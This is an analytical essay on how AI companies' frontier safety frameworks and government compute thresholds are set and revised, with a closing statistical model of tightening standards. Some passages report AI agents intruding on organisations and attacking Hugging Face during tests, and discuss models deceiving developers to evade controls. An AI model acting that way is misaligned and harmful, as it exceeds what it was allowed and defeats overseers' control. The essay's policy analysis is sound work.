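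Most of these frameworks contained few firm promises that competition could weaken. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The grades assess only the documents, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company behaves badly.

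### Anthropic's promise and its early revisions

Anthropic had made a firmer promise. The May 2025 version of its policy still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", so the company would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

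By then Anthropic had already loosened several requirements, often after finding them hard to carry out. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that a model could be scaled up considerably after a test without crossing a threshold. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one.

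The same October 2024 revision weakened the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had concluded that the level of this ability it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, so reaching that level would now only prompt further evaluation. But Anthropic also tightened the evidence standard by requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, which it could not make for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

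Anthropic has said that its October 2024 revision ended its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. But its changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025, less than two months before the first ASL-3 model. Anthropic's stated reason there is that the promise would add unnecessary complexity.

Critics have also claimed that Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security just before the launch it governed, and they are right about the timing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised.

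Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. The comparison may be right, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic cited no new evidence for the change, and it could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard.

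### What version 3.0 replaced

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic intends to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It will promote the industry recommendations, which are more demanding, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The two lists differ most at the higher thresholds. One of these covers models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, develop new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that these attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require security at about SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic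 itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share what it learns with policymakers.

At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends safeguards strong enough to stop even malicious employees, including the chief executive. The company itself plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It had previously promised to keep risk below an acceptable level, but at these thresholds its own plans consist mostly of activities that it could complete while the risk remained high. For lesser biological help and for sabotage by its own models, Anthropic still expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee it.

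In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers all its public models. If it justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Anthropic does not have to stay more protective than the rival, as OpenAI does under its clause, but it needs higher-level approval.

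Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and a model could come close to one without anybody being able to show that it had crossed. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. RAND considers its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

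In the policy itself, Anthropic gave most weight to competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen." It changed the policy because it expected that a rival might force it to, though none had yet done so.

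Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no threshold or required safeguards for them. Some critics say that version 3.0 dropped the cyber category, which is therefore only partly right. None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 covers cyberattacks, and neither do any in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic did not explain the omission in its announcement. It had no cyber threshold in place when Claude broke into three organisations during tests in 2026.

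### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, defined for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
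- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

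These rules don't cover the case where Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is probably when a delay would do the most good but also set Anthropic back the most. They also reverse the evidence standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. It added safeguards then because it was uncertain about the model, but now it has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

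The rules became relevant within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it intends to reflect its definition of "highly capable". Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold by itself. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

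On a plain reading, the finding does not require Anthropic to delay anything. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead seems unlikely. Strong evidence that every competitor can contain catastrophic risk also seems unlikely, given the incidents at OpenAI and Google that year. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to ask whether its safeguards kept the risk acceptable and wait if they did not.

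### Would a lone pause have helped?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer on if-then commitments and now works at the company, have defended the rewrite, arguing that a company that pauses alone lets less careful developers take the lead. This is plausible for an open-ended pause. If Anthropic stopped for two years, its safety research would soon concern outdated models, and customers would move to its competitors.

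The argument is much weaker against short delays, as Anthropic has since shown by announcing its six-week delay to pretraining without a matching promise from any rival. Amodei still calls a full halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic could have written that distinction into its policy in February, for example by promising limited delays even when it had no clear lead.

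Karnofsky also argues that rigid commitments distorted the company's priorities. The policy's history partly supports this, since the three-month testing interval did take time from better tests. But rigid commitments also produced Anthropic's best-known safeguard, the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic credits the need to comply with ASL-3 for its increasingly accurate classifiers. It hopes the roadmap will push it in a similar way, although the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention, but missing either goal would not have been a reason to hold back a model.

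Critics answer that conditional promises let all companies weaken their safeguards together. The rules on delay partly support this. If Anthropic waits for strong evidence that its competitors are careful, and Google DeepMind's adoption of its own measures may depend on what others do, both can keep their promises without adding the safeguards. The same promises would hold both companies to a high standard if both were already careful. But neither company has to act first, so the promises provide no way to get from the first situation to the second.

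*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. This seems a fair judgement of the disclosure rules. It is a less convincing defence of dropping the pause, since Anthropic had met ASL-3 at what it called reasonable cost and had not yet tried to meet anything higher.

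### Revising a threshold as it approaches

Another criticism is that revising a threshold just before a model reaches it makes the threshold meaningless. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its lower threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 no longer contained that threshold in its old form. Little was lost in practice, because crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals, and it was already publishing reports on that risk voluntarily.

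The threshold that remained, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, has changed more than once. In version 3.0 it applied to a model that could compress two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the progress itself, and in version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the progress. The choice makes the threshold harder to reach, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency:

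normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times
double the rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times

On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that AI might then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, while the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. This position is coherent, but it means that AI could take over much of the company's research without triggering the threshold if other sources of progress dwindled at the same time.

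The exact definition mattered almost immediately, because the estimated acceleration was so close to the threshold that small changes in wording could decide whether the models had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

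There is no public evidence that the July change decided the outcome. The current wording also lets Anthropic count progress that it expects but has not yet observed, and the company used that provision in November to declare the threshold met. So the revisions did not stop Anthropic from making a finding that it may have an incentive to avoid. The bigger loosening came earlier, in February, when Anthropic changed what follows from such a finding.

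Other changes since February have been mixed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in situations its rules do not cover, and in the current text it promises to "strongly consider" doing so. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it reduced the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because of the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. This weakens an internal check, because Anthropic had cited the wide readership as a protection against misleading redactions.

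In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It is stricter in one respect, because the weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to that of COVID-19, where previously the harm had to be far greater. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists through the entire process, where previously significant help was enough. Anthropic suggests measuring this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this keeps rivals' later releases from making a new model look harmless.

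### Stated causes and actual ones

The table sorts the loosenings by the main reason the developer gave. Where a developer gave more than one, the table lists each.

| Loosening | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often and drops its fixed buffer | October 2024 | Infeasibility |
| Anthropic stops treating autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 | October 2024 | Better understanding |
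| Anthropic drops its promise to define each level in advance | March 2025 | Infeasibility, in the form of needless complexity |
| OpenAI removes the Low and Medium levels | April 2025 | Better understanding, since the levels had no practical use |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | April 2025 | Better understanding of which harms belong in the framework |
| OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological weapons to research | April 2025 | Infeasibility |
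| OpenAI adds its competitor clause | April 2025 | Rivals |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | May 2025 | Better understanding |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | February 2026 | Rivals, infeasibility and slow government action |
| Anthropic stops listing cyber operations | February 2026 | None |
| Anthropic requires more help from a model before its upper weapons threshold applies | May 2026 | Better understanding |
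| Anthropic narrows its automated research threshold | April and July 2026 | Better understanding |
| Anthropic guarantees fewer employees an unredacted risk report | July 2026 | Secrecy and company growth |

Rivals' conduct accounts for only two of the thirteen changes, the competitor clause and the end of the pause promise. These two matter more than most of the others because they affect whether the company has to meet its own standard at all, while the rest mostly adjust a particular test, threshold or safeguard. Competition may also have contributed to changes that the developers explained differently. When a developer calls a safeguard infeasible, part of the reason is sometimes that it is too expensive to build while rivals release new models every few months. The same safeguard might be affordable if every developer had to build it.

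Better understanding is the hardest reason to assess. If a developer were simply learning, one would expect its revisions to tighten thresholds about as often as they loosen them. Some of Anthropic's revisions did tighten them, adding a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025. But two of its loosenings came within about a week of when they could make a difference: the insider exclusion before the Claude Opus 4 launch, and the narrower research threshold before the July assessment. An innocent explanation is that companies read their own rules most carefully when they are about to apply them. A developer could make that explanation easier to believe by naming the evidence that changed its mind, or by letting a revision take effect only after the next model.

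## How do governments set and revise thresholds?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause, and OpenAI could drop persuasion from its framework, because each company had written its own rules. A company cannot rewrite a law in the same way, but the European Union and the three American states that have legislated set only one threshold themselves. It is an amount of training computation that determines which developers have duties, including having a safety framework. Developers still choose the capability thresholds at which a model needs safeguards, so they decide how strict their frameworks are.

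### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online edition, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

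The threshold can misclassify a model, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the provider must still notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

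The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons, but does not mention incidents. So an accident could lead the scientists to warn about one model without giving the Commission an obvious reason to change the threshold for all models. As of late July 2026, the number had not changed from the original Act.

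Providers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the Code has its provider define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that the Code could matter little if regulators did not classify models correctly.

### One number in three states

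California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their capability thresholds, their safeguards and the risks from internal use of their models. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a common template. The New York and Illinois laws,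 which came later, are stricter in places. Both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

The definitions of catastrophic risk in all three laws limit arguments from marginal risk. They exclude information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't exempt its model's help with a weapon by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help. This is stricter than Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe. However, the definitions only determine which risks a framework must address, and a developer may still write a competitor clause into its framework.

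### How an incident could change the law

The table compares who can change each standard and what information reaches them.

| Standard | Trigger | Who can change it | What feeds into a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technical progress, while expert alerts can add single models |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each provider defines | The provider, for its own tiers | The provider's own reviews |
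| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature | Yearly recommendations on definitions from 2027, and a separate incident report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Legislature, though the regulator can add reporting duties | Yearly report on incidents with recommended changes from 2028 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Same as California | Legislature | Yearly report on incidents with recommended changes from 2029 |

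California connects incidents to its threshold least directly. Its Office of Emergency Services reports on incidents, while its Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, one office reviews the incidents and can recommend changes to any part of the law. New York's design seems better, because the people who propose changes will have read the incident reports.

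Yet the reports may leave out the incidents that matter most. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would qualify only under the deception category, if at all. New York's office may include any other information it considers relevant, but developers have no duty to report such an attack to it as an incident.

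### How a fixed number drifts

A compute threshold can become stricter or looser without anyone amending it. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers can afford a training run above the threshold, so the law covers more of them. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects this to widen the reach of SB 53. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. They let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so models as capable as those the legislators had in mind fall below the threshold.

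Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, gives rough figures for both trends. Take a model that needed exactly 10²⁵ operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. After t years, an equally capable model would need

10²⁵ / 3ᵗ operations

By August 2026, training a model of equal capability takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the threshold. The new model is as dangerous as the original, but the presumption doesn't cover it. A smaller developer that began with training runs of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and also tripled its computing power every year would reach the threshold over the same two years. Progress may now be faster, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled in a year. If efficiency rose ninefold each year, the computing power needed for equal capability would fall to a ninth of the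 threshold in one year.

Whether a legislature should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as computing power grows, but if it is meant to cover every model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. With the same factors of three, the threshold after two years would be 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first purpose and 1.1 × 10²⁴ for the second, which is 81 times lower.

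California's Department of Technology must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" of development, which probably means raising the threshold over time. The legislators acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The EU AI Act is less clear about which way its threshold should move. Making it "reflect the state of the art" suggests raising it, but the Act's reference to better algorithms could justify lowering it.

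Counting rules can deal with some of the drift, but not when a developer finds a better algorithm. They can cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gets much of its ability with less computation. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines require the developer to count the computation used for the original model when working out whether the small one is a general-purpose model under the Act. The American laws count further training of an existing model but do not mention distillation into a new one.

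Some of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed valued compute thresholds because computation is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others thought developers could game the thresholds and that they would quickly become ineffective. Most agreed that a compute threshold should not be the only test of whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Current laws are consistent with this view, since a developer that exceeds the threshold must assess and disclose risk but may still release its model.

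### What has moved the laws so far

The first American compute threshold lasted about 15 months. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Republicans had campaigned against it as an obstacle to innovation, and no finding about the risk from such models prompted the revocation. States adopted the same number in their own legislation, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes its use in the Illinois bill.

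California's SB 53 is considerably narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut the model down completely, yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis quotes his objection that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the legislators cut, including all four of those requirements.

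They also made the threshold harder to update. SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise the bill's definition of a covered model each year by regulation, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Legislators have good reason to keep control over who must obey a law, but they may take years to revise a threshold that is continuously becoming outdated.

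New York similarly narrowed its law after the legislature passed it. The version legislators approved in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

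Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump issued an order targeting state AI regulation, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. Federal pressure may have helped the case for a weaker law, but the wish to match California could explain the changes on its own. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes even the amended act as in tension with the administration's efforts to replace state laws with a federal one.

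Illinois moved in the other direction by requiring the audits that California had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, several days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions, so the law was not a response to those incidents. The Daily Herald quotes a supporter who presented the law as a way to stop "a handful of actors" from evading accountability.

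The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems later that month. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems are defined by uses such as recruitment, so the delay does not affect the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards were not ready and because it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which had already harmed people.

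Apart from those bans, politics explains these changes better than any observed outcome does. Competition also played a part, but mostly because governments were concerned for their own industries, not because of a particular developer's release. States also have a reason to copy one another, since companies prefer a single set of rules. This led New York to lower its requirements to California's level, though Illinois still went further. Companies were also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to another California State Assembly analysis, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

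### Enforcing a company's own promises

The state laws make voluntary frameworks enforceable. In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. California also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, which would make broken commitments harder to hide.

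But all three laws let a developer change its framework, and even weaken it, without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could act on the new version for up to 30 days before the public sees it. California's law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Even if that promise had been part of a framework under the law, Anthropic would have had to publish only the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway.

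A developer's option to amend its framework matters more than the size of the fine. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover, earns about $58 million in six weeks. If keeping a promise to delay a model for six weeks cost it a tenth of that, it would lose nearly $6 million, while the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The fine might not deter it from breaking the promise, though bad publicity and the prospect of further violations might. But a company that planned ahead could first amend its framework to remove the promise, and pay no fine.

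These laws can also discourage ambitious promises. A company risks a penalty if it promises to stop training at a certain capability and then continues, but it risks very little if it promises only to "consider" stopping. Neither California nor New York sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" topics such as thresholds and safeguards. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for vagueness but still lets the developer choose the threshold.

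The Illinois audits will make breaches easier to find, but they share this limitation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, auditors will check compliance with the act's framework requirements and examine the company's internal controls. A developer could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework. Access may also be difficult, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, gives auditors the unredacted documents but lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking.

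### OpenAI's second framework

A developer can reduce its legal exposure without weakening its main framework by writing a separate one for regulators. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and publicly summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI also continues to use its Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

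The fines probably do not cover some of OpenAI's strictest commitments under this arrangement. The Preparedness Framework includes a guideline to halt development at Critical, but the compliance framework has no explicit equivalent. In the compliance framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. That framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where they might circumvent oversight.

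California could still argue that the Preparedness Framework counts as a frontier AI framework, which the law defines broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices. The law also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

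The legal framework covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and interference in elections, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in 2025. The Code of Practice requires providers to assess the risk of manipulation, so European rules seem to have brought the subject back. They have not yet produced a working threshold. OpenAI describes three capability tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release.

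The wording also leaves OpenAI considerable freedom. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to keep doing so, and a regulator would struggle to show a breach if it stopped. One would expect such wording from a company trying to limit its liability. However, it is weak evidence that the law caused OpenAI to write so cautiously, since the company's voluntary documents contain similar wording.

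OpenAI's procedure for revising its legal framework gives incidents a larger role than the laws do. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and may consider new capabilities, new safeguards and "other incidents affecting the industry", among other factors. Its legal department oversees changes, and material changes go to a board committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary. The legal framework has no competitor clause, unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI used that clause to lower its safeguards, it would still have to keep the remaining risk within the legal framework's limits, unless it revised those limits too.

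## Does tightening after bad outcomes converge on an adequate standard?

A standard that gets stricter after every harmful event and slightly looser after every harmless release can reach an adequate level even if nobody knew that level beforehand. Statisticians have proved this for a very simple rule. But this only works if people survive their mistakes and hear about them soon enough to react, and both conditions are doubtful for the most dangerous AI systems. No developer or government is known to set its standards by such a formula, so applying the rule to AI safety is only an illustration, though it shows fairly precisely what correction by evidence requires.

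### A rule that corrects in both directions

Put strictness on a scale from 0, where a developer releases everything, to 1, where its precautions prevent all harm. After each release, the developer updates its standard:

new strictness = old strictness + g × (Y − r)

Y is 1 if the release led to a harmful event and 0 otherwise, r is the tolerated rate of such events, and g is the step, which sets the size of each correction.

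With r = 0.01 and g = 0.1, an event raises strictness by 0.099 and a clean release lowers it by 0.001, so it takes 99 clean releases to offset one event. On balance, strictness rises if events happen more than once in 100 releases and falls if they happen less often.

Adding up the changes over T releases gives

final strictness − initial strictness = g × (number of events − r × T)

and dividing both sides by g × T gives

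average event rate − r = (final strictness − initial strictness) / (g × T)

If strictness stays within fixed limits, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as releases accumulate, so the average event rate approaches the tolerated rate. This holds even if the developer does not know how dangerous its models are or how much each safeguard helps.

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) introduced the idea behind the rule by showing how an experimenter can find the level at which an average response equals a target, adjusting the level from one trial to the next. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) applied a rule of the form above to forecasting. The forecaster gives a range that should contain the outcome, say, 90 percent of the time, then widens the range after a miss and narrows it after a hit. The paper proves that the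 share of misses approaches the target however the world changes. In tests on swings in share prices, the method's share of misses stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a method that never adjusted failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

Their proof lets the setting go past its limits by up to one step. For a safety standard, a strictness of almost 1.1 would mean keeping every precaution in place for longer before relaxing any. Strictness can then change by at most 1.1 in total, so the average event rate is certain to be within 0.01 of the target after 1.1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,100 releases. Ten developers sharing a standard and each releasing ten models a year would take 11 years to reach that number, and the event rate could still be nearly twice what society tolerates.

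The guarantee also covers only the average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the guarantees for more regular data. Eleven harmful releases in a row followed by 1,089 harmless ones would meet the 1 percent target exactly.

Strictness never quite settles. Suppose the chance of an event is 2 percent at a strictness of 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at 1, so that the right level is 0.5. Starting from 0, the rule covers half the distance to 0.5 in about 350 releases on average. Strictness eventually fluctuates mostly between about one-third and two-thirds. A step one-tenth as large would keep it mostly between 0.45 and 0.55 but would take ten times as long to get there. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability, and in their analysis a larger step is better when the right level moves faster.

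### What a one-way ratchet does instead

A one-way ratchet drops the part of the rule that loosens:

new strictness = old strictness + g × Y

If strictness starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 after each event, it reaches 1 after ten events, and harm stops. The ratchet therefore leads to at most ten events in total, however many models developers release, whereas under the two-way rule events continue at a rate of one per hundred releases. If each event is very bad, this is a strong argument for the ratchet.

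The ratchet stops tightening the standard when bad outcomes stop, which may not be at the right level. In the example where the right level is 0.5, the standard reaches it after about 320 releases on average, then keeps tightening and reaches the maximum after about 1,460. The formula doesn't include the tolerated rate of bad outcomes, so it ignores what is given up to prevent outcomes that society would have accepted. A lucky run can also leave the standard too loose for a long time. At a strictness of 0.3, which is too low in this example, there is about a one-in-four chance of 100 releases in a row without a bad outcome.

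Excessive strictness may reduce safety in some ways, since safeguards draw on the same limited staff and computing power. A rule that allowed only tightening would have stopped Anthropic from lengthening its testing interval, even if the company was right that the longer interval allowed better tests.

### When correction fails

The two-way rule needs some setting that is safe. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to how cautiously a machine acts and calls this condition "eventually safe". Some level of caution must bring the average risk down to the tolerated rate within a fixed number of steps. A forecaster can always meet the condition by giving a range wide enough to cover everything, but a robot moving through a crowd may have no equivalent. In the paper's simulations, when the rule made very small adjustments, the robot barely reacted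 to pedestrians and hit them.

Withholding a model, the obvious safe setting for an AI developer, is not enough if the model can do harm during testing, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Convergence also takes longer when safeguards are slow to reduce risk. By Lekeufack and colleagues' formula, if the strictest setting takes 20 releases to bring the risk down, the guarantee in the example takes 3,000 releases, up from 1,100.

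Some catastrophes also leave no chance to correct the standard afterward. Suppose each release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster from which society could not recover. Over the 1,100 releases needed for the rule's guarantee to hold, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 67 percent. A rule that starts out lax and is tightened only after harm is therefore unsuitable for such risks, however well it performs on average.

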